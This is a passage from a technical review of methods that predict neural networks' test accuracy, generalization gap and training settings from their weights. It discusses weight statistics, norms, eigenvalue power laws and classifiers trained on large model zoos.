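Its R² is 0 among the working networks alone, so it is useless for choosing between them, even though its overall score matches the best scores in the Small CNN Zoo.

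The Small CNN Zoo has many failed networks, but the rankings show that its predictors do more than identify them. In the invented zoo, about half of all pairs contain one failed and one working network. The predictor orders only these pairs correctly, which gives a τ of about 0.5, or up to about 0.8 with versions of τ that adjust for ties. The trees reached 0.93 on CIFAR-10, so they must also have ordered many networks correctly within the failed and working groups.

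A more direct test is to remove the failed networks. Unterthiner and colleagues report no separate score for the working ones, but Tran and colleagues repeated their evaluation on networks above a series of accuracy thresholds. These are the values of τ for StatNN and for their own meta-model, Transformer-NFN:

| Networks included | StatNN, MNIST | Transformer-NFN, MNIST | StatNN, AG News | Transformer-NFN, AG News |
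|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.881 | 0.905 | 0.841 | 0.910 |
| Above 20% accuracy | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.839 | 0.908 |
| Above 40% | 0.868 | 0.895 | 0.812 | 0.897 |
| Above 60% | 0.860 | 0.895 | 0.813 | 0.896 |
| Above 80% | 0.856 | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.890 |

On MNIST, the 20% threshold removes networks that are guessing. AG News has four classes, so guessing gives 25%, and the lowest threshold that removes guessing networks is 40%. Removing these networks barely lowers the scores on either dataset. Among MNIST networks above 80% accuracy, StatNN orders about 93% of pairs correctly, compared with 94% in the full zoo.

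This is good evidence that weight statistics can rank working networks, but weaker evidence about the R² scores in the Small CNN Zoo. Most of the transformers have high accuracy, so removing the failed ones leaves a similar population. Tran and colleagues also report only τ, which doesn't measure how many points of accuracy the predictions are off by. The networks above 80% still differ in optimizer, learning rate and other settings, so a predictor could be ranking them by those settings. The larger networks discussed earlier don't settle the question either, because Schürholt and colleagues deliberately included underfitted ResNet-18s in their phase-transition zoos.

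The failed networks therefore probably inflate R² in the Small CNN Zoo, but it isn't clear by how much. A predictor that gets an R² of 0.98 there would probably score lower on working networks alone.

### Shuffled and rescaled weights

Unterthiner and colleagues also took the trees fitted to raw CIFAR-10 weights, altered the weights of 1,000 test networks, and measured how far the predictions moved. The average changes ranged from 0.013 to 0.135 on the 0-to-1 accuracy scale, or from 1.3 to 13.5 percentage points:

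| Change to the weights | Average change in the prediction, in points |
|---|---|
| Shuffle within each convolutional layer | 1.3 |
| Multiply all weights by 2, 10 or 100 | 4.0 to 4.7 |
| Shuffle within the last layer | 5.9 |
| Shuffle within every layer | 6.7 |
| Shuffle across the whole network | 11.0 |
| Multiply all weights by 0.1 | 11.4 |
| Multiply all weights by 0.001 | 13.5 |

The shuffles within layers keep biases and connection weights separate. Mixing them makes the changes larger (3.1 points for the convolutional layers and 8.9 for every layer), as expected if the trees rely on biases.

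Shuffling within the convolutional layers changed the predictions least, although it would normally ruin a working network. The average prediction moved by only 1.3 points, less than the trees' typical error of about 2 points on intact networks. The average includes networks that were already at chance, which makes the change look smaller, and the trees rely heavily on the last layer, which this shuffle leaves unchanged. Even so, the trees would rate many ruined networks as good ones.

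The results for rescaling are harder to interpret. Unterthiner and colleagues describe the predictor as invariant to factors above 1, but an average change of 4 to 5 points is substantial when accuracies in this zoo have a standard deviation of about 11.5. They also assume that multiplying a ReLU network's weights by a constant never changes its accuracy, which is generally false when later layers have biases, as the two-neuron example showed.

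The rule is exact if all the biases are zero, or if the biases in layer ℓ are multiplied by c^ℓ instead of c, which matches how the signal scales up to that layer. In the four-layer networks of the zoo, multiplying everything by c scales the image's contribution to the class scores by c⁴, but the output biases only by c. With c = 0.1, the output biases become 1,000 times larger relative to the image's contribution. A network could then predict the class with the largest bias for nearly every image, and its accuracy would fall to about 10%. If the trees predicted a lower accuracy for such a network, that prediction would be correct. The study compares the predictions before and after rescaling but not the accuracies, so it can't show whether the changes were mistakes. The rule also fails for about half the networks in the zoo, even without biases, because they use tanh.

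*Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026) reports a cleaner test on ReLU networks from the Small CNN Zoo. The test rescales and reorders neurons in ways that leave each network's function unchanged. Both the training and test sets include one altered copy of each of their networks alongside the original. StatNN's τ is 0.915 without altered copies, 0.894 when the scaling factors go up to 10, and 0.516 when they go up to 10,000. A meta-model with scaling symmetry built in stays at about 0.92 in all three cases.

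StatNN's predictions therefore depend on the sizes of weights, which can change without affecting what the network does. Part of the drop may occur because it is hard to fit a neural network to inputs that span several orders of magnitude.

### What might the predictors be measuring?

Predictors may detect properties of the function that the network has learned, such as useful filters. If so, the predicted accuracy should stay the same when the weights change but the function doesn't, and fall to chance level when shuffling destroys the function. StatNN fails both tests, because its predictions become less accurate when neurons are rescaled and it can't detect shuffling within a layer. It still scores highly on intact networks, so predicting accuracy in this zoo doesn't require information about how the weights are arranged within each layer.

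The meta-model with scaling symmetry is better evidence for this explanation, because it predicts equally well without using the arbitrary scale of each neuron. But it still may not be detecting the function. Rescaling hidden neurons doesn't change the output biases, so the meta-model could use those biases to spot failed networks.

Predictors may instead estimate accuracy from traces that the hyperparameters leave in the weights. At least one setting, the optimizer, leaves a visible trace, since bias patterns under SGD differ from those under the other optimizers. If such traces were the whole explanation, the weights should predict accuracy no better than the hyperparameters themselves. Weight statistics do predict it better, which counts against this explanation but isn't decisive. As noted earlier, the fitting set may be too small to learn how the hyperparameters combine, and the weights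 may simply show their combined effect more directly.

Networks trained with the same settings but different seeds would provide a sharper test, because traces of the settings can't help predict which of them is better. The Small CNN Zoo has only one seed for each combination of settings, so it can't be used for this.

The predictors might also measure how far training has moved the weights from their starting values. This could work well in a zoo with many failed runs, because a network whose weights have barely moved has usually learned little. If so, bias ranges should track accuracy, as they do on CIFAR-10. Shuffling weights within layers should matter little, since it preserves their sizes, which also matches the results for the convolutional layers.

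Distance is difficult to separate from quality, though, because poor networks are often ones that training has barely changed. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) compares two networks trained on satellite images, one of them for only three weight updates. That network has low accuracy, and 99.1% of its first-layer weights are still within their initial range. The paper notes that the effects of low accuracy therefore can't be separated from those of little training.

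Fine-tuned networks, which start from already useful weights, show that the distance weights move in training can't be a general measure of quality. In *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers*, Falk, Meynent and colleagues (2025) trained ten vision transformers on ImageNet, a large image collection, and fine-tuned each in 24 ways on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. They measured the distance moved in fine-tuning as the square root of the summed squared weight changes. Among the networks above 65% accuracy, the average distance was 448 with AdamW (a variant of Adam) and only 3.2 with SGD.

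The accuracies differed far less. For networks with supervised pre-training and a linear final layer, the averages were:

| Optimizer | Learning rate 0.003 | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.9% | 83.7% | 83.1% |
| SGD | 76.0% | 68.9% | 5.2% |

With SGD at the highest learning rate, the weights moved very little, yet accuracy came within 8 points of the best AdamW average. Larger movements could also accompany lower accuracy. Among all networks above 65% accuracy, the weights moved an average distance of 513 at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest, but AdamW was about 3 points less accurate at the highest rate than at the lowest. Nearly all SGD runs at the lowest learning rate failed, and a measure of distance might detect that kind of failure.

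Falk and colleagues found that the link between distance and accuracy in this zoo depends on the starting point and the optimizer. If a predictor had learned to associate greater distance with higher accuracy in small networks trained from scratch, it would misjudge many of these transformers. They didn't fit an accuracy predictor to this zoo, so their results don't show what such a predictor would use.

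## Can the gap between training and test performance be read from weights?

The predictors described so far mostly estimate test accuracy. A predictor that does this very well can still be useless for estimating the generalization gap, and vice versa.

The networks in the Small CNN Zoo don't overfit, so a predictor's R² of 0.98 on test accuracy could come entirely from estimating how well each network fits its training images.

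A predictor can have a high R² on test accuracy without predicting how the gap varies between networks. Suppose that in a hypothetical model zoo, training accuracy has a standard deviation of 11.5 points, and the gap varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. A predictor that determines training accuracy exactly and subtracts the average gap has a mean squared error of 1 on test accuracy. The variance of test accuracy is 11.5² + 1² = 133.25, so R² = 1 − 1/133.25 ≈ 0.99. The predictor's R² on the gap is 0 because it implies the same gap for every network.

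In zoos with overfitted networks, a predictor can get a decent score on the gap just by estimating training accuracy, because a network can't have a large gap unless it fits its training data. With ten equally common classes, for example, a network with 15% training accuracy that only guesses on new images has a gap of 5 points, while one that has memorised its training set can have a gap of 90. This may explain part of the R² of 0.53 to 0.67 that Schürholt and colleagues got for the gap in their phase-transition zoos, which deliberately include underfitted networks.

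Training every network to the same training performance avoids both problems. Any differences in test accuracy are then differences in generalization. When training error is zero, for example, the gap equals the test error, as Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues note in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020).

### Norms as measures of complexity

Many candidate measures for predicting the gap come from learning theory. A generalization bound is a proven upper limit on a network's test error, often its training error plus a term that grows with the network's complexity. The complexity measure is often a norm, a single number for the size of the weights. The intuition is that a network with small weights can't change its output sharply between similar inputs, which leaves it less room to memorise individual examples.

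For deep networks, almost all of these bounds are too loose to be useful as numbers. Researchers therefore test something weaker, which is whether networks with larger values of a measure have larger gaps. Three common norms are:

- **Parameter norm:** the square root of the sum of all squared weights.
- **Product of spectral norms:** the spectral norm of a layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch an input, and this measure multiplies the spectral norms of all layers.
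- **Path norm:** take every path from an input to an output, multiply the weights along it, square the results, add them up and take the square root.

For the two-neuron network from the introduction, leaving out the biases, the paths have products 2 · 3 = 6 and −1 · 0.5 = −0.5. The path norm is √(36 + 0.25) ≈ 6.02. Rescaling the first neuron by 10 changes the other two norms a lot, even though the network computes the same function:

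| Measure | Original | First neuron rescaled by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | 3.77 | 20.03 |
| Product of spectral norms | 6.80 | 11.68 |
| Path norm | 6.02 | 6.02 |

### Ranking 2,187 networks by their gap

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested about 40 measures in a controlled experiment. They chose three values for each of seven hyperparameters (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimizer) and trained a CIFAR-10 network for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. With repeats and a second set on SVHN, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

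The researchers trained each network until its cross-entropy loss, a penalty for giving the correct class too little probability, fell to about 0.01, and discarded the few that never reached that target. Most of the networks then had at least 99% training accuracy. If training had stopped after a fixed number of epochs, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone could have predicted the gap. Even the tiny remaining differences in loss had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.15 with the gap.

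An overall τ can reward a measure for picking up a single influential hyperparameter. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues therefore also compute τ within small groups of networks that differ in only one hyperparameter. Averaging over the groups gives a score ψ for that hyperparameter, and the average of the seven scores is Ψ:

Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

A measure that ordered networks perfectly by depth, and at random otherwise, would have an overall τ of 0.36 but a Ψ of only 0.11.

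These are some of the results on CIFAR-10. Positive scores mean that larger values of the measure go with larger gaps, as theory suggests they should:

| Measure | ψ for dropout | ψ for learning rate | ψ for depth | Overall τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | 0 | 0 | −0.91 | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Product of spectral norms | −0.72 | −0.72 | −0.91 | −0.56 | −0.48 |
| Distance from starting weights | −0.83 | −0.72 | 0.53 | −0.26 | −0.34 |
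| Parameter norm | −0.52 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Path norm | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | −0.20 | 0.54 | −0.91 | −0.30 | 0.12 |
| "Sum" of Frobenius norms | −0.20 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Sharpness (needs training data) | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

For each of the seven hyperparameters, networks with a larger product of spectral norms tend to have a smaller gap between training and test performance, the opposite of what the measure should predict. Dropout is part of the reason, because more dropout usually narrows the gap but in these networks also went with larger norms.

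The two Frobenius rows show how much the overall τ depends on the treatment of depth. (A layer's Frobenius norm is the parameter norm of that layer alone.) The product and the "sum" have identical scores for the other six hyperparameters, but for depth the product scores −0.91 and the "sum" scores 0.91. This difference raises the overall τ from −0.30 to 0.42, the best result in the table for a measure that uses only weights. A τ of 0.42 means ordering about 71% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

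Depth also explains most of the path norm's success. The path norm's overall τ is 0.37, barely above the 0.36 that depth alone would give. On SVHN, ordering the networks by depth gives a τ of 0.62, compared with 0.56 for the path norm. The path norm carries some information beyond depth, since its Ψ is 0.31 and depth alone would give 0.11, but simple rules about the training settings do better. Assuming that more dropout means a smaller gap scores 0.97 for dropout, compared with 0.27 for the path norm. Similar rules score 0.73 for learning rate and 0.74 for weight decay, where the path norm scores 0.05 and 0.34.

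A measure that ranks networks backwards can still help a meta-model, which can learn to reverse the sign. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues also measured how much each norm reduces the uncertainty about which of two networks has the larger gap, regardless of direction. Measures built on spectral norms did best by this standard. One of them removed about 22% of the uncertainty, but under 10% when the depths of both networks were known. A meta-model fitted to networks of different depths might therefore learn little from this measure beyond each network's depth.

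Sharpness predicted the gap better than all of the norms. The version in the table measures how far the weights can move, relative to their size, before training error reaches 10%. Networks that tolerated larger changes tended to have smaller gaps. But measuring sharpness requires training data, so it can't predict the gap from weights alone.

### Averages can hide failures

Dziugaite and colleagues argue that a theory of generalization should be judged by its worst case, and they re-tested 24 measures on that basis. An average can hide a complete failure, since a measure that is right 95% of the time in nine situations and always wrong in a tenth still averages about 86%.

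They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN to zero training error, with different depths, widths, learning rates and training-set sizes. They then compared settings that differ in one respect only, such as three layers versus four. Ten seeds per setting give 100 pairs of networks for each comparison. If G and G′ are the gaps of the two networks in a pair, and C and C′ are their values on some measure, the sign error is

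SE = ½ · E[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)]

where E is the average over pairs and sgn is +1 or −1 depending on the sign of the difference. A measure that always picks the network with the larger gap has a sign error of 0, a coin flip has 0.5, and a measure that always picks the wrong one has 1. In practice the researchers gave more weight to pairs with a larger difference in gap, and they ignored differences too small to distinguish from measurement noise. This mattered most for width, where only 328 of 4,000 comparisons remained.

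All 24 measures, including those that use training data, had at least one comparison with a sign error of 1. The effect of changing depth was especially hard to predict. On CIFAR-10, no measure did much better on average than chance, although Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues had found measures that predicted it well. The two groups used different hyperparameter ranges, and most of the earlier networks used dropout while the later ones didn't. So even the average performance of a measure depends on which networks it is tested on.

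Norms predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the other measures did. Most measures reflected the benefit of more training data, but some bounds based on Frobenius norms grew with the size of the training set in shallow, narrow networks.

Judging a practical tool by one total failure among hundreds of comparisons is harsh. Someone ranking networks from a familiar population may care more about the average, but the poor average results for depth would matter to them too.

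Dziugaite and colleagues use a linear classifier to explain why a norm might work in one population and fail in another. Doubling all the classifier's weights changes none of its predictions, so its test error can't depend on its norm. Yet a valid bound on the error of a support vector machine includes the norm. This method picks the smallest weights that separate the classes by a set margin, so if small weights are enough, the classes must be well separated. The norm is informative only because of how the training method chose the weights, and the connection may disappear with a different method.

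Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures*. They looked for generalization measures that apply to single layers, which would help with tuning layers during training, and report some that are effective across architectures, datasets, hyperparameters and stages of training. However, training accuracy usually changes between stages, so a measure's success across stages may partly reflect how well a network fits its training data.

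### Margins need the training data

In 2018, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues published a method for predicting the gap between training and test performance. For each training image, they estimate how far the network's internal response is from the nearest point where the predicted class would change. They estimate this distance, called a margin, in several layers, then fit a linear formula that predicts the gap from the distribution of margins.

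Margins are still informative when training accuracy is 100%. Two networks may label every training image correctly, but one may have most images far from the boundary between classes, while the other has many that are only just on the right side. The second network will probably make more mistakes on slightly different images. Measuring margins requires the images as well as the weights, because the weights only determine where the boundary is.

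Hidden-layer margins also have no exact formula, and approximating them takes a lot of computation and may be inaccurate, according to Unterthiner and colleagues. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues note that the networks in the 2018 work didn't vary in depth and could have very different training errors, so its results isolate the gap less cleanly than their own.

In their controlled test, they tried a simpler margin, the correct class's output score minus the highest score among the other classes, taken at the 10th percentile over the training images. Its overall τ with the gap had a magnitude of only 0.12. This doesn't discredit the hidden-layer method, because the output margin depends on the scale of the last layer. Doubling that layer's weights and biases doubles the margin without changing any prediction.

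### Power laws in the eigenvalues

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a measure that needs only weights but uses more information than a norm. Take a layer with an N × M weight matrix W, where N is at least M, and compute

X = WᵀW / N

The M eigenvalues of X describe how strongly the layer stretches inputs in different directions. If the weights were independent random numbers, the eigenvalues would mostly stay within a limited range. Training creates correlations between the weights, which tend to produce a long tail of large eigenvalues. Martin and Mahoney fit a power law to this tail, so that the density of eigenvalues near λ is

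ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α), for λ between λ_min and λ_max

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, and the software chooses the λ_min that gives the best fit. A small exponent α means the density falls slowly and the tail is heavy. The theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization predicts that better-trained layers have smaller exponents, with values near 2 for networks that generalize well.

To score a whole network with L layers, they multiply each layer's exponent by the log of its largest eigenvalue and take the average:

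α̂ = (1/L) · Σ α_ℓ · log₁₀ λ_max,ℓ

Lower values of α̂ are supposed to indicate better networks.

A standard estimate of the exponent for a tail of n eigenvalues, ignoring the upper limit, is α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min). Here is the calculation for three invented layers with five eigenvalues each in the tail (real layers often have hundreds):

| Layer | Eigenvalues in the tail | α | log₁₀ λ_max | α · log₁₀ λ_max |
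|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 5, 10 | 2.09 | 1 | 2.09 |
| B | 10, 10, 20, 50, 100 | 2.09 | 2 | 4.17 |
| C | 4, 5, 5, 8, 10 | 3.43 | 1 | 3.43 |

For layer A, dividing each eigenvalue by the smallest one and multiplying the results gives 100, so α = 1 + 5/ln 100 ≈ 2.09. Layer B's eigenvalues are ten times as large as A's, but its α is the same, because multiplying a whole layer by a constant changes its scale but not these ratios. Layer C has the same largest eigenvalue as A, but its eigenvalues are closer together, so its α is higher. A network of these three layers would have an average α of 2.53 and an α̂ of 3.23.

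α doesn't depend on the scale of a whole layer, but it generally changes when single neurons are rescaled, so it isn't fully invariant under scaling symmetry. The method also ignores biases, which were among the most informative weights in the Small CNN Zoo.

### Published vision and language models

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2020), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, applied these measures to hundreds of published networks. They used no training or test data, only the weights and the accuracies that others had reported. For four series of image classifiers, they fitted a straight line between each measure and the reported test error. The R² scores were:

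| Series | Networks | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | α̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 6 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-1K | 19 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

These high scores are weak evidence about generalization. The target is test error, and training accuracy isn't held constant. The DenseNet line has two free parameters fitted to only four points, and the R² is computed on the same points. In the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet series, the shallowest network is the least accurate and the deepest is the most accurate, so counting layers might predict test error about as well. The ResNet-1K result is more meaningful because it covers 19 networks, and α̂ beats both norms there.

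The summary of the broader analysis covers 108 of more than 400 vision networks. It includes only architectures with at least five networks and a positive correlation between the measure and test error. Excluding architectures where the correlation was negative makes the measure look more reliable than it is.

The language models in the study are OpenAI's GPT and four sizes of its successor, GPT-2, all tiny by current standards. Martin and colleagues say GPT was poorly trained because its dataset was deficient. GPT-2 small has the same number of layers as GPT but was trained on more and better text.

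| Model | α̂ |
|---|---|
| GPT | 7.01 |
| GPT-2 small | 9.62 |
| GPT-2 medium | 9.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 7.67 |
| GPT-2 XL | 7.17 |

α̂ falls as the models improve from medium to XL, as it should. But it is lowest for GPT, which Martin and colleagues consider poorly trained. They attribute this error to some GPT layers with unusually small spectral norms, which lower α̂.

The plain average of α gets this comparison right, since it is lower for GPT-2 small than for GPT, where some layers have exponents as high as 12. But it barely differs among the larger models (3.82 for medium, 3.97 for large and 3.81 for XL). Neither measure ranks all five models correctly, and choosing between them requires knowing which models are poorly trained, which is what they were meant to detect.

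### The 2020 competition and Simpson's paradox

In 2020 NeurIPS hosted a competition on predicting generalization in deep learning. Entrants had to propose a "robust and general complexity measure" that would be informative about the causes of generalization. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, analysed networks that the organisers had released, including 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 networks of another convolutional design trained on SVHN.

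The organisers scored entries with a causal score similar to the one used by Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues. It tests whether a measure still gives information about the gap once some of the hyperparameters are known. The organisers applied it to all the networks in a task together. Martin and Mahoney instead split the networks into groups of the same depth, within which only settings such as batch size, dropout, weight decay and sometimes layer width varied. They focused on six measures that need only the final weights, and tried to predict test accuracy.

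Their main finding is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend across a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. Four invented networks show how it works:

| Network | Norm | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow 1 | 5 | 80% |
| Shallow 2 | 6 | 82% |
| Deep 1 | 2 | 90% |
| Deep 2 | 3 | 92% |

The rule "a smaller norm is better" orders all four shallow-deep pairs correctly but both same-depth pairs incorrectly, so its τ is (4 − 2)/6 = 0.33 overall and −1 among networks of the same depth. Anyone using the rule to choose a dropout rate for the deep network would pick the worse option.

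The spectral norm behaved this way on the SVHN networks. Across all of them, smaller norms went with higher accuracy, but at fixed depth the trend was reversed. The exponent α had the opposite problem, with smaller values going with higher accuracy at fixed depth but with lower accuracy overall. These are the average values of τ between each measure and test accuracy within the groups. Each measure should have a negative score:

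| Measure | CIFAR-10 groups | SVHN groups |
|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| Log Frobenius norm | 0.07 | −0.57 |
| Average α | −0.41 | −0.63 |
| α̂ | 0.11 | −0.53 |

Only the average α has a clearly negative score on both tasks. This is encouraging, but a test on new networks would be more convincing. Martin and Mahoney were testing their own method, and they introduced the average α as a quality measure after a preliminary analysis of the same networks. The groups are also small, with at most about two dozen networks each.

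Martin and Mahoney argue that α̂ solves the problem by combining a measure that works across depths with one that works at a fixed depth. The paradox does disappear on SVHN, but on CIFAR-10 α̂ is nearly useless at fixed depth. Its τ is between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six groups and 0.70 in the sixth, a strong correlation in the wrong direction.

Estimating training accuracy isn't enough to predict test accuracy for the same networks. In four of the six CIFAR-10 groups, higher training accuracy went with lower test accuracy. A predictor that had learned from the Small CNN Zoo to associate higher training accuracy with higher test accuracy would tend to rank the networks in those four groups backwards.

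### With training accuracy held fixed

None of the weights-only measures in these tests reliably predicts the gap once training accuracy is fixed. The best ones rank around 70% of pairs correctly in one population of CIFAR-10 networks, but much of the signal comes from depth. Every measure that Dziugaite and colleagues tested fails completely in at least one comparison. More recent work hasn't changed this conclusion. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile, and reports results for three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST.

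These measures are mostly fixed formulas, though, whereas a meta-model could combine many statistics and learn how each relates to the gap. A fair test would fit a meta-model to thousands of networks with the same training loss, then compare it with a predictor that uses only the hyperparameters. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues studied 2,187 networks that would be suitable, but they tested each measure separately.

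The phase-transition zoos suggest that reading the gap from weights would be difficult. Schürholt and colleagues divide networks into five phases. Networks in two of these phases fit their training data well and have smooth, well-connected loss landscapes, but only one of the two phases contains networks that generalize, while those in the other are overfitted. The two phases differ in whether networks trained with different seeds give similar outputs, a property that simple weight statistics predicted poorly in the pilot experiment.

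## Can the optimizer, learning rate and initialization be recovered from a trained network?

Training settings are easier to recover from a network's weights than the generalization gap is. Most of the evidence comes from *Classifying the classifier* by Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020), who trained meta-models to identify these settings from the weights.

### 16,000 networks with random settings

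Eilertsen and colleagues trained 16,000 convolutional networks and chose each network's settings at random. The architecture also varies among 13,000 of them, which have 6 to 10 layers and between about 20,000 and 390,000 weights. The other 3,000 share one architecture with 92,868 weights. They saved 20 checkpoints per network, evenly spaced from the start of training to the end, for a total of 320,000.

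| Setting | Options | Accuracy of random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN, STL-10 | 20% |
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128, 256 | 25% |
| Augmentation | on, off | 50% |
| Optimizer | Adam, RMSProp, SGD with momentum | 33% |
| Activation function | ReLU, ELU, sigmoid, tanh | 25% |
| Starting weights | constant, normal, Glorot uniform, Glorot normal | 25% |
| Filter size | 3, 5, 7 | 33% |
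| Convolutional layers | 3, 4, 5 | 33% |
| Fully connected layers | 3, 4, 5 | 33% |
| Width of convolutional layers | 16, 32, 48 | 33% |
| Width of fully connected layers | 64, 128, 192 | 33% |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 to 0.005 | not tested |

STL-10 is a set of small photographs with only 5,000 training images. Augmentation means randomly shifting, rotating and recolouring the training images. ELU is a variant of ReLU that gives negative outputs for negative totals, levelling off at −1. The Glorot methods draw smaller starting weights for layers with more connections.

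All the networks use batch normalization, which shifts and rescales each neuron's summed inputs to a standard mean and spread across each batch of examples. Without it, most runs with difficult settings failed. Training lasted at least 20 epochs and stopped when accuracy on held-out images kept falling or stopped improving.

Eilertsen and colleagues wanted to know how training settings affect the weights of working networks, so they removed the runs that had failed to learn. The cut-offs were 80% test accuracy on MNIST, 50% on Fashion MNIST and SVHN, and 25% on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. This left about 10,500 of the 13,000 mixed networks and 2,600 of the 3,000 uniform ones. The classifiers therefore can't succeed by detecting failed networks, as the accuracy predictors might.

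Few networks that combine constant starting weights with sigmoid survive the filter, because that combination did far worse than any other. A classifier that recognises constant starting weights could therefore rule out sigmoid in most cases without finding any trace of the activation function itself. The researchers gave their deep classifiers equal numbers of networks for each option of the setting to be predicted, but that doesn't remove the correlations between settings.

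### Statistics and raw weights

The simpler of their two classifiers is a support vector machine, which separates the networks with one option from all the others. It uses a boundary that is as far as possible from both groups, and they tried both straight and curved boundaries. Its input is eight statistics: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles.

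They computed these eight numbers both for the weights and for what they call the weight gradients. The name suggests the gradients that drive training, the slopes of the error with respect to each weight. But Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2024), in *Model-invariant weight distribution descriptors for visual exploration of neural networks en masse*, reuse the same features and give the formula:

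∇θᵢ = θᵢ₊₁ − θᵢ

Here θᵢ is the i-th number in the list of weights, so a "gradient" is the difference between one weight and the next. For the weights 0.2, −0.4, 0.8, 0 and −0.1, the differences are −0.6, 1.2, −0.8 and −0.1. Computing them requires no training data or knowledge of the training run.

The differences between neighbouring entries carry some information about arrangement that ordinary statistics discard. Neighbouring entries often belong to the same filter, and a filter that responds to sharp edges has larger jumps between its entries than a smooth one. The drawback is that the differences can change when neurons are reordered.

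For the networks with a shared architecture, the researchers computed the 16 features separately for each of six types of weight in five layers, which gives 5 · 6 · 16 = 480 features. The six types are connection weights, biases and four batch normalization values per neuron (a learned scale, a learned shift, and a stored average and variance). The researchers left out the output layer, which was the most informative single layer for predicting accuracy in the Small CNN Zoo.

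The other classifier is a deep network that takes the raw weights as input, arranged in one long sequence. Its 15 convolutional layers slide small filters along the sequence, and 6 fully connected layers follow. The classifier has about 10.9 million weights but was trained on only 1,758 networks. To get more training examples, the researchers used the last four checkpoints of each training run.

### What the classifiers recovered

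Given the whole network, the deep classifier could predict the dataset, augmentation, optimizer, activation function and initialization with what Eilertsen and colleagues call "fairly high accuracy". It couldn't do this for batch size, the sixth setting. The paper plots the accuracies as bars without giving their values, so the comparisons here are rough.

A linear support vector machine with 480 statistics came close to the deep classifier, especially for the dataset, the optimizer and the activation function. This fits the results for predicting accuracy, where per-layer statistics worked better than the raw weights. But logistic regression, which is also linear, did no better than guessing on the features. Two methods this similar shouldn't differ so much if both are fitted well, so the failure probably came from a fitting problem, such as features on very different scales, rather than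 a lack of information.

Random guessing is also a lenient baseline for some settings, because a classifier can score well above chance without being able to distinguish every option. Adam and RMSProp work in similar ways, so a classifier might recognise SGD perfectly but only guess between the other two. Its accuracy would be (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or 67%. Likewise, a classifier that recognises constant and normal starting weights but can't tell the two Glorot methods apart would get 75%.

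The researchers used the coefficients of the linear classifiers to see which statistics mattered. The dataset was most strongly linked to the extremes of the differences between neighbouring weights in the first layer, whose filters respond directly to the images. The optimizer was linked to the biases of the convolutional layers, and the activation function to the averages that batch normalization stores in the fully connected layers. No particular layer or type of weight stood out for the initialization.

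### What 5,000 consecutive weights give away

Eilertsen and colleagues then trained classifiers on fragments of networks. Each classifier receives 5,000 consecutive weights from a random position in a network, but no information about the position or the architecture. A fragment is about 5% of an average network, ranging from little more than 1% of the largest to a quarter of the smallest.

The deep classifiers that read these fragments did very well compared with those that read whole networks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fragment classifiers trained on about 8,000 networks instead of 1,758 and saw a new random fragment each time. Initialization was the easiest property to identify, followed by the activation function and the optimizer, and all three were generally easier to identify than the dataset.

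With only 16 features from an unknown location, simple statistics lost most of their advantage. Linear classifiers did poorly, and nonlinear ones did better but mostly stayed far behind the deep classifiers. The statistics again worked best for identifying the initialization. This would make sense if initialization mainly affects the overall spread of the weights, while the other settings leave finer patterns.

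The researchers also trained classifiers on only the convolutional part of the networks or only the fully connected part. The dataset was easier to recognise from the convolutional part. Classifiers could partly recover the size of the convolutional filters from the fully connected layers alone, which shows that a choice in one part of the network can affect the weights in another.

Prediction accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the fragment length doubled, over a range from 100 to 20,000 weights. Longer fragments helped most in predicting the activation function, which seems to leave a more spread-out trace in the weights than the dataset does.

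The results on fragments also complicate the claim that the optimizer shows mainly in the biases. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed all biases and batch-normalization numbers from the test networks, and the deep classifiers did about as well as before. Most fragments contain few of these numbers because the first fully connected layer of the shared architecture has 65,536 connection weights in one unbroken run, about 70% of the network. A support vector machine's coefficients show which features that classifier used, but other parts of the network can carry the same information.

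### Where and when the traces appear

Because the classifiers accept fragments from anywhere, Eilertsen and colleagues could test them at every position in the networks and at all 20 checkpoints. They plotted the results as maps, with position on one axis and training progress on the other.

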